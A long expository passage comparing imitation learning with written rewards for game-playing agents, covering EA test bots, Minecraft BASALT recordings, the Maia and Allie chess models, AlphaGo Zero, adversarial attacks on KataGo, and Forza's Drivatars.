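Game companies often want an agent that plays like a particular sort of person, even if it loses. In *Winning Isn't Everything*, Zhao, Borovikov and colleagues (2019) describe this work at the publisher Electronic Arts, which uses such agents to test unfinished games and to play alongside or against customers. They define skill as how efficiently an agent completes its task. They define style as how a player engages with the game and what makes it enjoyable, and admit that this definition is vaguer.

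The designers of one shooting game wanted test players with different styles, such as an aggressive one, a sniper who waits in a good spot for enemies, and an explorer who avoids fights. The team thought a reward for a person's style would be hard to write, so it had designers demonstrate the behaviour.

The first version of the agent was close to a look-up table. It searched the recordings for moments that matched the current situation and the last few actions, then chose at random among the actions people had taken at those moments. If there was no match, it rounded the numbers describing the situation more coarsely and tried again. About five minutes of demonstrations were enough to get started. The team also proposed a measure of style that compares how often each short run of actions occurs in two sets of play. Designers could use it to check whether an agent had kept the style they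 demonstrated.

For another project, a two-a-side sports game, the researchers used a written reward and still got a useful difference in style, without anyone demonstrating how teammates divide the work. Agents earned or lost 1 point for a goal and 0.8 for gaining or losing the ball. An agent that trained with a weak teammate became the main scorer. The researchers then trained a second agent as the scorer's partner, with exactly the same reward, and it learned to defend. It scored 26% of the goals in their matches, while its partner scored 50%, and it spent more effort on winning the ball back and passing it forward.

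Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues at Electronic Arts (2022) compared demonstrations and rewards directly in *Towards Informed Design and Validation Assistance in Computer Games Using Imitation Learning*. They built a tool that lets a level designer play through a level, watch an agent copy the route, and take back the controller to correct it. For comparison, they used two agents with hand-written rewards. One had a simple reward based on distance to the goal, which the researchers also call sparse. The other had a carefully tuned reward that led it through a series of smaller goals.

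Each cell below gives the success rate, the training time and the distance from the demonstrated path (lower is closer):

| Task | Imitation | Simple reward | Tuned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a door and reach the goal | 95%, 1 min, 6.8 | 91%, 5 h, 8.4 | 95%, 4.5 h, 8.1 |
| Follow a complicated route | 90%, 4 min, 7.7 | 0%, 18 h, 28.1 | 92%, 14 h, 9.5 |
| Cross a city that keeps changing | 81%, 13 min, 46.1 | 0%, 16 h, 80.2 | 86%, 4 h, 16.8 |

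In the city, the agent with the tuned reward did slightly better than the imitation agent at reaching the goal, though with five training runs per method, that difference could be chance. It also stayed much closer to the path the person had demonstrated, and that difference is far too large to dismiss as chance.

This result makes sense given that the designers wanted the agent to take a certain route. Somebody who knows the route can mark points along it and give a reward for reaching each one, so it isn't a tacit preference. Sestini and colleagues reply that a game designer couldn't realistically do this, because the reward was very specific and took many rounds of adjustment. They are probably right, but in that case the advantage of imitation here was that it saved hours of expert work, not that it captured something a reward couldn't express.

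They also surveyed 16 professional game and level designers, who rated what a testing agent should offer on a scale from 1 to 7. Exploring beyond the demonstrations to find bugs scored highest, at 6.8, and adapting to variations scored 6.5. Exact imitation scored 4.6, the second-lowest of nine ratings. One designer complained that showing an agent how to get round a car shouldn't be a level designer's job. The survey was small and concerned only testing, but these designers seem to have wanted an agent that behaved like players in general, including those who do something unexpected, more than one that copied the designers themselves.

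### Do recordings show what players want?

The first step of the argument, that players can't state their preferences, is only partly true. BASALT's organisers stated quite a lot. They explained that harming a village included taking animals from existing pens, damaging houses or farms, and attacking villagers. They broke down the quality of a house into questions about its location, materials and looks, how well it matched the village, and whether the player had left unnecessary blocks behind.

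They had no program that could answer those questions about a house. People can often name a preference when asked without being able to define it precisely enough for a reward. This is less of an obstacle than it was in 2022, because a language model can now evaluate play against a written instruction, as one did for Gran Turismo with some human help.

Players' preferences shape how they play. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* takes a strong version of this claim, treating a playing style as a projection of the player's beliefs, values and intentions. But a style also depends on the player's ability, the time available and who is paying.

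The BASALT recordings came mostly from 20 contractors who earned $20 an hour and followed written instructions. The instructions told them to spend less than ten minutes on a house, and the average recording lasts six and a half minutes. The same people might build something different in their free time. In 67 recordings, the player kept going after finding a cave, explored it and looked for others. Another player finished a waterfall and stared at it for three minutes until the time ran out.

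That player may have been admiring the waterfall or just earning an easy dollar. Nobody can tell from the recording, because behaviour alone doesn't reveal what someone was trying to do. Such recordings make up less than 1% of the collection and probably did little damage to training, whereas the time limits and instructions applied to nearly all of it.

Even a perfect record of how people like to play wouldn't show how they want an AI to play. This matters most when the AI is an opponent. Zhao and colleagues note that an opponent with unreasonably fast reactions can feel unfair, and that one that is easy to beat may suit a beginner but becomes boring after a few matches. Players don't express these preferences in their own moves.

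Suppose a player loves sniping and hates being sniped. An opponent cloned from recordings of this person will snipe, which the player doesn't want to face. If the player always quits when an enemy sniper appears, the recordings contain some evidence of that dislike. But behavioural cloning would teach the agent to quit in the same situation, not to stop sniping. To use that evidence, a designer would have to recognise the quitting as a complaint and change the opponent, and cloning has no step for that.

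Imitation suits teammates better, because players often want a partner to follow the same conventions they do. But an attacker may prefer a partner who defends, and the attacker's own recordings contain few examples of defending.

Other preferences are missing from the demonstrations because players had no occasion to show them. In the shooting game, people rarely got stuck against obstacles, so the demonstrations had few examples of getting free, and the agent could become blocked and act erratically. Everyone involved presumably wanted the character to walk round obstacles, but Zhao and colleagues had to add a hand-written rule for this.

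Demonstrations can show what people choose not to do when they have the chance. BASALT's players could have attacked a villager at almost any moment in a village but rarely did, so a model that copies them well should rarely do so either. However, the organisers gave players water buckets for the mountain task and not for the two village tasks. The recordings therefore provide very little evidence about whether players would mind an agent flooding a village, although the answer is obvious to anyone who has read the instructions.

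### What gets lost in copying

Even if a preference affected the recorded play, researchers may remove it before training starts. One team in the 2021 competition dropped sneaking and sprinting from its agent's actions so that it would have fewer to learn. The training code that Milani and colleagues published with the BEDD recordings deletes the moments when a player did nothing, so an agent can't learn from the remaining data to pause at a viewpoint. Both choices make learning easier but discard information about pace.

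The training objective can also give a preference very little weight. In BASALT, players ended each attempt themselves, usually by pressing Escape, which recorded their judgement that the house was finished. An average house takes about 7,800 frames at 20 frames a second, and the key press occupies one of them.

A policy could ignore the house and give Escape a chance of 1 in 7,800 on every frame. Under the cloning objective, it would score ln(1/7,800), or about −9, on the frame where the player stopped, and lose about 1 more point over all the other frames. A policy that predicted the right moment perfectly would score only about 10 points higher over the whole recording, the same gain as predicting the player's other actions better by 0.0013 points per frame. A model can thus score very well as an imitator without learning when a house is finished.

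Some teams worked around the problem by putting back, by hand, patterns that the recordings already contained. Obsidian, the runner-up in 2021, found that its agent tended to stop too early, so it let the agent end an attempt only when the policy gave that action a high enough probability. The third-placed team in 2022 increased the weight of rare actions during training. It also wrote rules for how the agent's behaviour should change after those actions, such as walking forward less once it had started building.

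Memory also matters, because a frame can look much the same before and after a player decides to look for a good view. A model with a short memory has little information to tell the two apart. *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents* (2024) attributes the cloning baseline's trouble with longer plans in the waterfall, pen and house tasks to its short window of past frames. Obsidian used a network with a longer memory, and its agent learned to stay near the waterfall it had just made and end the task there.

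## Which method plays more like people, and which plays better?

An agent's performance is much easier to measure in chess and Go than in a task like making a beautiful waterfall, where nobody can say exactly how far it falls short. Every game of chess or Go has a definite result, websites hold millions of recorded human games, and researchers have built both imitators and reward-maximisers, so they can compare the two on the same positions.

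### Predicting the move a person will play

In 2020 McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg built Maia using the network design of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source version of AlphaZero. They trained Maia to predict the moves that people made on Lichess instead of those that a look-ahead search preferred in self-play.

The team trained a separate version for each of nine rating bands, using 12 million games per version. Accuracy ranged from 46%, when the 1900 version predicted the moves of players rated 1100, to 52.9%, when it predicted the moves of players rated 1900. Each version was most accurate near the band it was trained on and gradually less accurate further away.

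On the same positions, Stockfish matched between 33% and 41% of human moves, depending on the version and the players. Stockfish was a conventional engine that judged positions by rules experts had developed and searched quickly through possible continuations. The strongest version of Leela matched 46%, the highest figure for a program that had learned without human games, but this only equalled Maia's lowest figure.

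Still, 46% is a lot for a program that has never seen a human game. The weakest Leela the team lists never got above 26%, so learning to win also taught the program many human moves. People are trying to win too, and some positions have one obviously good move, such as recapturing a piece.

But neither engine could imitate players of a particular level. One mid-strength version of Leela matched 40% of players' moves whether they were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900. Every version of Stockfish predicted strong players' moves better than weak players', even when it could look only one half-move ahead. A designer can't create a believable beginner just by weakening a strong engine.

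### Why looking ahead made Maia less human

Leela and AlphaZero don't simply play the network's first choice. Before each move they run a tree search, which explores possible continuations and returns most often to the promising ones. At each step, the search follows the move with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

P(s, a) is the probability the network assigns to move a in position s. N(s) is the number of times the search has visited s, and N(s, a) is the number of times it has tried a there. Q(s, a) is the average result the network predicts after the move, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, and c sets how widely the search explores. When the search ends, the program plays the move it tried most often.

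Suppose 60% of players would capture a pawn and 30% would retreat a bishop, but the capture loses a piece three moves later. After the search tries each move five times, the average value might be −0.5 for the capture and 0.2 for the retreat. With c at 1.5, the capture scores −0.5 + 1.5 × 0.6 × √10 / 6, or about −0.03, and the retreat scores about 0.44. The search keeps trying the retreat and ends up playing it, although twice as many people would capture the pawn.

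McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that ten of these look-aheads lowered Maia's accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points. They left the search out, so Maia plays the move its network gives the highest probability. Giving the network the previous 12 half-moves raised accuracy by about 3 points, presumably because a player's recent moves are some evidence of their plan.

### One model for every level, and a model of hesitation

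The nine Maias were separate networks, so their predictions could be inconsistent across rating levels. They might predict that players rated 1300 and 1500 would find the right move but players rated 1400 would miss it. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced them with a single network that takes both players' ratings as input. In the paper's tests, it predicted players' moves correctly 53.25% of the time on average, against 51.39% for the best of the original versions.

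Maia-2's predictions also changed more smoothly with the player's rating. The probability of the correct move rose steadily with rating in 27% of positions, compared with 1% for the original versions. Changing the player's rating altered the predicted move up to 22% of the time, while changing the opponent's rating did so at most 6% of the time.

People also expect an opponent to hesitate over hard decisions and to give up lost games. *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) describes Allie, a program that copies these habits too. Allie treats a game as a sequence of moves, much as a language model treats text as a sequence of words, and it learned from 91 million fast online games. For each position, it predicts the next move (resigning counts as a move), the eventual winner and how many seconds a person would think.

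The predicted thinking times correlated with the real ones at 0.697 (1 would be perfect), but tended to be too short. Allie resigned in 86.4% of the positions where the person had resigned, and in only 0.1% of those where the person had played on.

Zhang and colleagues then brought search back, with the number of look-aheads proportional to how long a person was predicted to think. Allie averages 50 look-aheads a move. This time accuracy rose slightly, from 55.7% to 55.9%, and the search helped at ratings of about 2300 and above. Players that strong calculate a lot themselves, so a program that calculates should resemble them more than it resembles a beginner.

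Search made a much bigger difference to playing strength. Zhang and colleagues put several versions of Allie and the original Maia on Lichess, where 2,412 people played 7,483 games against them. The aim was for each program to play exactly as well as its opponent, whatever the opponent's rating:

| Program | Average gap from opponents' level (Elo) | Performance against players rated about 2500 |
|---|---|---|
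| Maia | 146 | 2138 |
| Allie without search | 127 | 2136 |
| Allie with the same search on every move | 80 | 2318 |
| Allie with adaptive search | 49 | 2528 |

Without search, Allie played about evenly with players rated below 2100 but scored only 11% against those above 2400. Predicting a strong player's moves fairly well is evidently not enough to play as well as that player. One serious mistake can lose a game, and an imitator that doesn't calculate will probably make more of them. With adaptive search, Allie played about as well as players rated 2500, a rating only about one in 250 Lichess players reaches, even though all its training data came from human games.

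Many players liked Allie, but several complained that it blundered late in the game or took a long time to move when it had only one reasonable option. All the players knew they were playing a program, which may have influenced their opinions.

### Maia-3

The latest model in this line is Maia-3, which Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) describe in *Chessformer*. Its network represents each of the 64 squares separately and adjusts how squares influence one another to suit the position. A rook affects squares far along its row, for instance, and that matters only while the rook is on the board. The researchers tested Maia-3 on the same 884,049 positions that Zhang and colleagues had used for Allie:

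| Model | Parameters | Move-matching accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Maia (the version nearest the player's rating) | 92 million in total | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 23 million | 52.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 175 billion | 53.7% |
| Allie without search | 355 million | 55.7% |
| Allie with adaptive search | 355 million | 55.9% |
| Maia-3, small | 5 million | 55.4% |
| Maia-3, medium | 23 million | 56.6% |
| Maia-3, large | 79 million | 57.1% |

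(GPT-3.5 is an old language model that OpenAI never meant to be a chess program. It received the games as text.)

The largest Maia-3 beats Allie with less than a quarter of the parameters and no search. Monroe and colleagues also used the design to make the chess engine Leela stronger. They trained a network to predict moves from Leela's self-play games. With this network, Leela gained more than 100 Elo points and beat Stockfish in several online tournaments. The same kind of network can therefore support human-like or superhuman play, depending mainly on whose moves it learns to predict.

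### Why no model will reach 100%

A model that is given the players' ratings can predict different moves for a beginner and an expert. It still can't be right every time because, as Tang and colleagues point out, even a single player doesn't always choose the same move in the same position.

The best possible accuracy is how often players choose the most popular move, averaged over all positions. Suppose players of a given level choose the most popular move 90% of the time in half the positions and 40% of the time in the other half. A perfect model would then score 65%. The actual maximum is hard to measure because a player rarely meets the same middlegame position twice, but 57.1% may be closer to it than it looks.

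A model should be able to imitate a player slightly more closely if it knows who is playing. An earlier method needed about 5,000 of a person's games to model them, or roughly 1,000 hours of play. Fewer than 1% of Lichess players have that many games. In *Learning to Imitate with Less*, Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025) got a similar improvement from 20 games with a model called Maia4All.

Researchers first trained Maia-2 further on players with long histories, so that it learned a separate set of numbers for each player. For a new player, another network finds the known players whose style is most similar and blends their numbers into a starting point. Training then adjusts only the new player's numbers. With 20 games per player, accuracy rose from 51.4% to 53.2%.

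The network that matches styles also picked the right person out of 1,100 candidates 89% of the time from about 20 games. This is a little surprising, because knowing who a player is improves the prediction of a single move by only about two points. Each move probably shows only a little of a person's style, which adds up over hundreds of moves.

Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026) argue in *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* that move-matching accuracy is a poor way to judge whether a program plays like a particular person. In their study of 16 leading players, including Bobby Fischer and Garry Kasparov, adapting Maia-2 to each player raised average accuracy only from 45.0% to 45.5%. Adding a search with 100 look-aheads cut it to 26.3%.

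They also compared the overall pattern of moves. Their program places every move on a two-dimensional map, with similar changes to the board close together, and divides the map into a 15-by-15 grid. It then scores the difference between how two sets of moves are spread over the grid, from 0 for identical patterns to 1 for no overlap. Two samples of the same player's games differed by 0.046 on average. The original Maia-2 differed from the players by 0.159, the adapted version by 0.141 and the version with search by 0.101.

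By this measure, the program that least often chose the player's move had the most similar style. Sogliuzzo and colleagues warn that search and the compression onto a map can both smooth out the pattern and make it look closer, so the similarity may be partly an illusion. The program's 26.3% accuracy is also well below Stockfish's on ordinary Lichess games, and Allie's search did not lower its accuracy in this way, so this search may have been picking odd moves. The study makes a good case for a second measure, but its map needs checking against the judgement of people who know these players' games.

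### AlphaGo Zero and the value of human games

Go provides a cleaner test of which method plays better. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained two networks with the same design. One learned to predict moves from recorded amateur games. The other, AlphaGo Zero, started with random moves and learned only by playing against itself.

After three days of training, the network trained on human games predicted 54.3% of the moves in a separate collection of professional games, compared with 49.0% for AlphaGo Zero's network. The human-trained player played better at first, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within the first 24 hours of training.

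AlphaGo Zero also learned things in a different order from people. After three hours of training, it played greedily to capture stones, much like a human beginner. It later discovered standard corner sequences that professionals use, and eventually played previously unknown variations more often. It learned ladders late, although these long zigzag captures are among the first things people learn.

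AlphaGo Zero then played two earlier versions of AlphaGo that had used human games:

| Opponent | Earlier result against people | Human input | AlphaGo Zero's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Lee | Beat Lee Sedol 4–1 | Started from expert moves, then improved by self-play; handcrafted input features | Won 100–0 |
| AlphaGo Master | Beat top professionals 60–0 online | Started from human games; the same handcrafted features | Won 89–11 |

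These scores are weaker evidence against human data than they look. AlphaGo Lee had an older network design, and Silver and colleagues estimate that two of the design changes made since were worth about 600 Elo points each. AlphaGo Master had the newer design, but the version of AlphaGo Zero that beat it had trained for 40 days with a larger network than in the first experiment. Master also differed from Zero in its starting point and its input features, so we can't tell from the match which of them mattered.

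The experiment with two identical designs is better evidence, but it compares pure imitation with pure self-play, so it doesn't show that starting from human games is harmful. AlphaStar, DeepMind's later StarCraft program, started from human games.

A program trained on human games can also have strengths that one trained by self-play lacks. In *Modeling the Centaur*, Shoresh and Loewenstein (2025) paired Maia with a version of Leela of nearly the same strength, both without search, and had them play as a team against Stockfish. When the two suggested different moves, a third program, the manager, chose between them.

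Counting a draw as half a win, Maia alone scored 40% and Leela alone 35%. A manager trained on the results of practice games raised the team's score to 54%. A manager that could simulate the game after each suggestion, knowing exactly how Stockfish would reply, raised it to 80%. No real player has that knowledge, but the result means that Maia and Leela often went wrong in different positions. With much stronger versions of Leela, the simulating manager still found useful moves from Maia, but the trained manager no longer helped.

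### Superhuman programs with blunders that people avoid

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested whether enough self-play removes every weakness a person could spot, as AlphaGo Zero's results might suggest. They used KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time, which also learned by self-play. They trained an opponent, known as an adversary, solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. During training, the adversary could check which moves KataGo's network favoured in any position, but could not see the network's internal numbers.

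The adversary needed less than 14% of the computing power that went into KataGo. It won more than 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, and 72% even when KataGo examined ten million positions per move.

It plays Go badly enough that amateurs beat it. It beats KataGo by luring the program into forming a large ring of connected stones and then surrounding the ring. KataGo doesn't respond in time and loses the whole group. Human experts have learned the trick and used it, without a computer's help, to beat several superhuman programs.

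An Elo rating can't describe the adversary's strength. A score of 97% against KataGo, which plays better than human champions, would put the adversary about 600 points above it, yet the adversary plays worse than ordinary amateurs. Elo ratings predict results well only when players who beat strong opponents also beat weak ones.

KataGo's developer responded by starting at most a few tenths of a percent of its self-play games from positions with these rings. That stopped the original adversary, but Tseng, McLean and colleagues then trained new ones in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). One used a larger ring and won 56% of games against the May 2024 version of KataGo, even when KataGo used 65,536 look-aheads per move. Another exploited a different flaw in the December 2023 version and could get it to give away two stones for nothing.

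The researchers tried two defences of their own. They put KataGo through nine rounds in which an adversary looked for a new attack and KataGo learned to resist it. A new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defended program, still won 81% of games against it at a superhuman setting. The researchers also trained a professional-level program with a different type of network, but it was also vulnerable to rings.

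Tseng and colleagues note that people can easily teach the defence to novices. They suspect self-play is responsible, because an opponent that is equally strong and judges positions the same way rarely tests a weakness they share. Sony had a milder version of this problem when cars that had raced only copies of themselves ran into the back of human players who braked early.

Copying people might not have prevented the blunder. Neither team attacked a program trained purely on human games. Large rings are probably rare in those games too, so an imitator might have learned just as little about them, and it would also have been a weaker player. The experiments do show that a program can beat every human champion and still lose in ways that would baffle a club player.

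### An unusually clear goal

Chess and Go suit written rewards better than most tasks do, because both players want exactly what the rules reward. Programs can also practise these games quickly. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in its first three days. So although self-play beat imitation in Go, that is no reason to expect a written reward to do better at building a house in Minecraft, where nobody can write an exact rule for success.

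The shared goal also makes self-play programs look more human. Leela could match 46% of people's moves because the people were pursuing what Leela's reward measured. The overlap should be smaller when a reward leaves out something players care about.

But imitation had the advantage of more data in chess. Each version of Maia learned from 12 million games, while the winning Minecraft team of 2021 had 40 to 80 recordings per task.

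Even Go's written rules leave out how people usually end a game, which is to stop once the outcome is clear and agree on which stones are dead. A program can't easily score a game that way, so KataGo and AlphaGo Zero trained under rules that count everything still on the board. The first adversary that Wang and colleagues trained exploited this by leaving a few hopeless stones inside KataGo's territory and getting KataGo to pass, which ended the game before KataGo had captured them. Most people would have called the game a win for KataGo, but under the rules it had trained on, the territory didn't count, so KataGo lost. The trick worked 99.9% of the time against KataGo without search, until Wang and colleagues added a hand-written rule against passing too early.

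## Does imitation copy human mistakes?

An agent trained to copy people can inherit four kinds of fault from them:

- errors of skill, where a player tries to do the right thing and fails, such as braking too late for a corner
- bad conduct, where a player does exactly what they meant to and somebody else suffers, such as ramming a rival
- idle or accidental input, such as putting the controller down to answer the door
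- a mixture of incompatible styles, which can go wrong even if every recorded player was good

A policy can mix driving styles badly even without averaging different drivers' steering angles. Suppose a car has stopped on the track ahead. Half the recorded drivers brake hard and stay straight, the other half keep their speed and swerve, and both groups avoid a crash. If a policy copies these proportions but chooses the pedal and the steering independently, a quarter of the time it will keep its speed and drive straight into the stopped car, which none of the recorded drivers did.

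A remedy for one of these faults may do nothing for another, or make it worse.

### Forza's Drivatars

Forza, Microsoft's racing series, has used imitation in publicly released games for longer than almost any other series. In the first Forza Motorsport (2005), the computer-controlled opponents, called Drivatars, learned from the driving of the console's owner. AI and Games' *How Forza's Drivatar Actually Works* (2021) explains that at each point on the track, a neural network produced one or more combinations of steering and throttle, with a confidence for each. The game used the combination with the highest confidence, which was the one most like the player's past driving. According to slides from Microsoft (2011), the game also prepared several racing lines before the race and switched between them for variety.

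Only the owner could train that Drivatar, so a badly behaved one was the owner's fault. Dan Greenawalt, creative director at the developer Turn 10 Studios, compared it to a Tamagotchi in Engadget's *Forza Motorsport 5's 'Drivatar' system fine-tunes the competition* (2013). Forza Motorsport 5 instead collected data from everyone who played online and sent their Drivatars into other people's races.

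Operation Sports quoted Greenawalt's example of how the new system picked up habits. Some drivers brake suddenly to upset the car behind. The system doesn't need a concept of this trick to learn it. If 300,000 players in a million do it, the system learns that people do it and where. The argument for imitation from the Minecraft tasks, that recordings contain things nobody thought to write down, also applies to this habit, which many players hate. Xbox Wire's promotional article *Forza Horizon 2* even listed opponents that bounce off your car in tight turns among the system's attractions.

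The studio did expect some trouble. Its community manager, Brian Ekberg, told Siliconera that weak drivers and players who deliberately spoiled races were two different problems. A weak driver's Drivatar kept learning as its owner improved, and players could choose their opponents' skill level. To limit the effect of players who spoiled races, the game stopped recording when someone drove against the traffic. Greenawalt said in ScreenCrush's *Forza Motorsport 5's Drivatars Will Drive Like Real People, Not Cheap AI* that it didn't record doughnuts either.

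But a player can drive the right way round the track and still push others off it. Players soon complained that Drivatars hit them as they slowed for bends, or braked and swerved in front of them on straights. Before the game came out, Greenawalt had offered another explanation for the collisions. He said people cut in front of a Drivatar, slammed on the brakes and got hit.

The studio then added limits one at a time. Forza Motorsport 6 had an option to make Drivatars more professional, so that they "won't drive like jerks", as Greenawalt told Gamereactor in *Your Forza 5 and Horizon 2 Drivatars are already racing*. According to Dexerto, the developers also stopped Drivatars from making deliberate contact if they belonged to people outside the player's circle of friends, however roughly their owners drove.

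For the 2023 Forza Motorsport, the studio stopped copying players' driving. Creative director Chris Esaki said they had "ripped it all out" because anyone who drove "like a little hooligan" passed that on to the game, according to GamerMatters' *AI Drivatars In New Forza Motorsport Won't Learn How To Drive* (2023). The new Drivatars kept the names and cars of a player's friends, but a computer drove each track 26,000 times to find the fastest line (Esaki, 2023, *Forza Motorsport's New AI and Physics Make Every Race Competitive*). In the studio's demonstration, the new opponent lapped one track 13 seconds faster than the hardest opponent in the previous game.

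The ramming continued, though it should have largely stopped if copying players had caused most of it. Video Games Chronicle's *Turn 10 addresses complaints about Forza Motorsport progression, AI and race regulations* quotes the studio naming "overly aggressive AI" as a top priority for early 2024. More than a year later, Turn 10 Studios' *Changes to Drivatar AI Coming in Forza Motorsport Update 20* (2025) still described collisions and cars leaving the track in traffic. The studio blamed how cars drove when they had to leave their ideal line, and trained them on several lines per track instead of one.

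The Drivatars are good evidence that the developer came to see copied behaviour as a serious problem, but weaker evidence of how much of the ramming came from copying. Nobody outside the studio has compared the same game with and without imitation. Sony's agents, which learned without human demonstrations, also shoved other cars aside until the team fixed their reward.

In 2026, players of Forza Horizon 6 complained that BowieKnife99, the most notorious Drivatar, kept forcing them off the road. This Drivatar may not be a copy of any human player. Insider Gaming's *Who is BowieKnife99?* says that many Drivatars in the game are based on real players but that this one seems to be the developer's own creation. Game Industry Library disagrees and says that none of the game's Drivatars learn from human driving any more.

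### What Maia-2 represents when it blunders

A Drivatar that rams people has copied behaviour its owner could have avoided. A chess beginner who leaves a bishop undefended usually didn't choose to, because they didn't see the threat. One might expect a chess program that imitates beginners to miss it too.

In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) checked this with Maia-2, the chess imitator that takes the players' ratings as an input. They collected more than a million positions where Maia-2 blunders at low rating settings but plays the best move at some higher setting and every setting above it. A blunder here is a move that lowers the player's winning chances by more than 10 percentage points. For each position, the network stays the same and only the rating setting changes.

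The researchers then listed 172 chess concepts that a program can check from the board, such as whether a particular piece is under threat. For each concept they trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the network's internal numbers whether the concept is present. The probes were about 96% accurate at every setting, and a probe trained at one setting also worked well at the others. If the low setting worked by keeping information about threats from the rest of the network, the probes should have been less accurate there.

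On its own this is only moderately surprising. The whole board is part of the input, so the information has to be in there somewhere, and the probes show mainly that it stays easy to find. A second experiment tested whether the network could use it. The researchers froze everything except the output layer, which turns the internal numbers into scores for moves and makes up 8.2% of the network. They retrained that layer to give the best move at every rating setting, with a separate copy for each of 71 concepts that had enough positions. These are the shares of best moves on positions that the researchers had kept out of training:

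| Rating setting | Original Maia-2 | Retrained output layer |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4% | 82.8% |
| 1200–1399 | 44.3% | 85.4% |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1% | 87.0% |
| 1600–1799 | 77.9% | 88.3% |
| 1800–1999 | 89.4% | 91.2% |

To check whether the new layers had memorised how to correct a beginner's errors, Jiao and colleagues trained another set using only the internal numbers from the highest rating setting. These layers had never received a beginner's version of any position, but they still found 80.0% of the best moves at the lowest setting. A layer trained on one concept mostly did worse than the original on positions that depended on a different one, so the training had not made the layers better at chess in general.

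An imitator can therefore represent more than its play shows. At the low setting, Maia-2 represents the attack on the bishop internally but still leaves the bishop there, because a player with that rating probably would. A single network that imitates everyone needs to represent threats to predict strong players' moves, and doing so probably also helps it predict which threats weak players will miss. Anyone who judged this network's abilities from its play at the low setting would badly underestimate them.

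The experiment has limits. The researchers picked positions that Maia-2 already solves at a high setting, so the retraining recovered only its existing best play. The concepts describe the current board, not plans several moves deep. Maia-2 also learned from players at every level, so a network trained only on beginners' games might represent much less.

### How a copy can beat its teachers

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained three models only on weak players' chess games from Lichess. The first model learned from players rated up to 1000, the second from players up to 1300 and the third from players up to 1500. The models received the games as text, with no picture of the board and no ratings. The first two reached a level of about 1500, well above anyone they had learned from.

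They managed this only when the researchers turned down the randomness. The program can pick moves in proportion to the policy's probabilities or lean towards the likelier ones. A setting called the temperature, τ, controls this:

new probability of move i = pᵢ^(1/τ) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/τ)

At τ = 1 the probabilities stay as they were. As τ approaches 0, the likeliest move takes everything.

Suppose that 60% of players find the best move in some position, and the other 40% split evenly among four bad moves. A model that copies these proportions will choose a bad move 40% of the time. A model that always plays the most common move will always choose the best one, even though many of the players it learned from did not. Now suppose that in another position 55% of players make the same mistake and 45% avoid it. The model that copies the proportions will avoid the mistake 45% of the time, while the one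 that always plays the most common move will make it every time.

| Temperature | First position: plays the best move | Second position: plays the blunder |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 55% |
| 0.5 | 90% | 60% |
| 0.25 | 99.7% | 69% |
| Close to 0 | 100% | 100% |

An imitation model that always chooses the most likely move is in effect taking a majority vote among the recorded players. This removes errors that vary from player to player but keeps the ones they share.

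The researchers proved that a copy can't beat its best teacher without something like this vote. Suppose three players would average 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 points from the same positions, and each is equally likely to have supplied any recorded move. A perfect copy of the mixture then averages 0.6, and the average of the players' scores can never be higher than the best player's score. The researchers also proved that the vote can work when no single teacher is good at every part of the game. If one player handles openings perfectly, another handles endgames perfectly, and each plays at random elsewhere, the good moves get the most votes in both phases.

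The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not play above 1500. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues suspect that the players it learned from made errors that were too similar. A 1000-rated player may resemble a 1500-rated player who makes extra random mistakes, but a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a 2000-rated player in that way. This fits the finding that the higher-rated groups' moves were less varied in positions that came up often enough to measure. With only three models, the explanation is plausible but largely untested.

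The ratings are also a little indirect. Each model played 300 games against three levels of Stockfish, which the researchers had rated through games against versions of Maia. This is very unlikely to explain a gain of about 500 points, but smaller differences between the models could be noise.

The gain came mostly from avoiding serious mistakes in a few positions rather than from playing slightly better everywhere. Even at the lowest temperature, the model trained on players rated up to 1000 chose Stockfish's top move only 30% of the time, up from 23% at a temperature of 1. A vote can only choose a move that somebody plays, so it could not have produced the new variations that AlphaGo Zero found in Go. The researchers say they have no evidence of novel solutions.

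### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is to filter the recordings and copy only the good players. In chess, developers can filter by rating, because the rules define winning and ratings are calculated from results. Driving manners have no comparable rating, so Forza's developers had to decide for themselves that reversing and doughnuts were bad. Their list of bad behaviours had gaps, just as a hand-written reward does.

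A longer list of rules could exclude reasonable driving. A rule against sudden braking on a straight would remove players who do it to annoy people, but also those who braked because someone had crashed in front of them. Filtering by speed wouldn't settle it either, since Greenawalt said that fast drivers tend to be cleaner but also cut more corners. Somebody has to decide whether cutting corners is skill or cheating, and in doing so they set a standard of good play after all. Their job may still be easier than writing a reward, because they only have to reject bad examples and can use the recordings for the rest of the behaviour.

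Skill conditioning, the method behind Maia-2, labels each recording with the player's level instead of discarding any. Choosing a high rating reduces blunders but doesn't directly control manners, because the label measures only skill. A designer who wants a "polite" setting needs people to judge which recorded players were polite. Even with the highest setting, the designer can't request better play than the recordings contain.

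Lowering the randomness of an agent's choices is tempting because it needs no labels or judges, but how well it works depends on how common the fault is. Suppose 30% of drivers brake right in front of a rival at one spot, and 70% cut the next corner. An agent that always takes the most likely action will never make the first mistake but will make the second on every lap.

Imitation can also make an agent stop permanently where a player would only pause. Suppose players entering a village usually stop to look around, and on any single frame 95% of those standing there press nothing. An agent that chooses actions in those proportions waits 20 frames on average, or one second at 20 frames a second, and then walks on. An agent that always takes the most likely action stands there forever, unless something else on the screen changes its prediction. Deleting idle frames from the training data avoids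 this but also removes the deliberate pauses.

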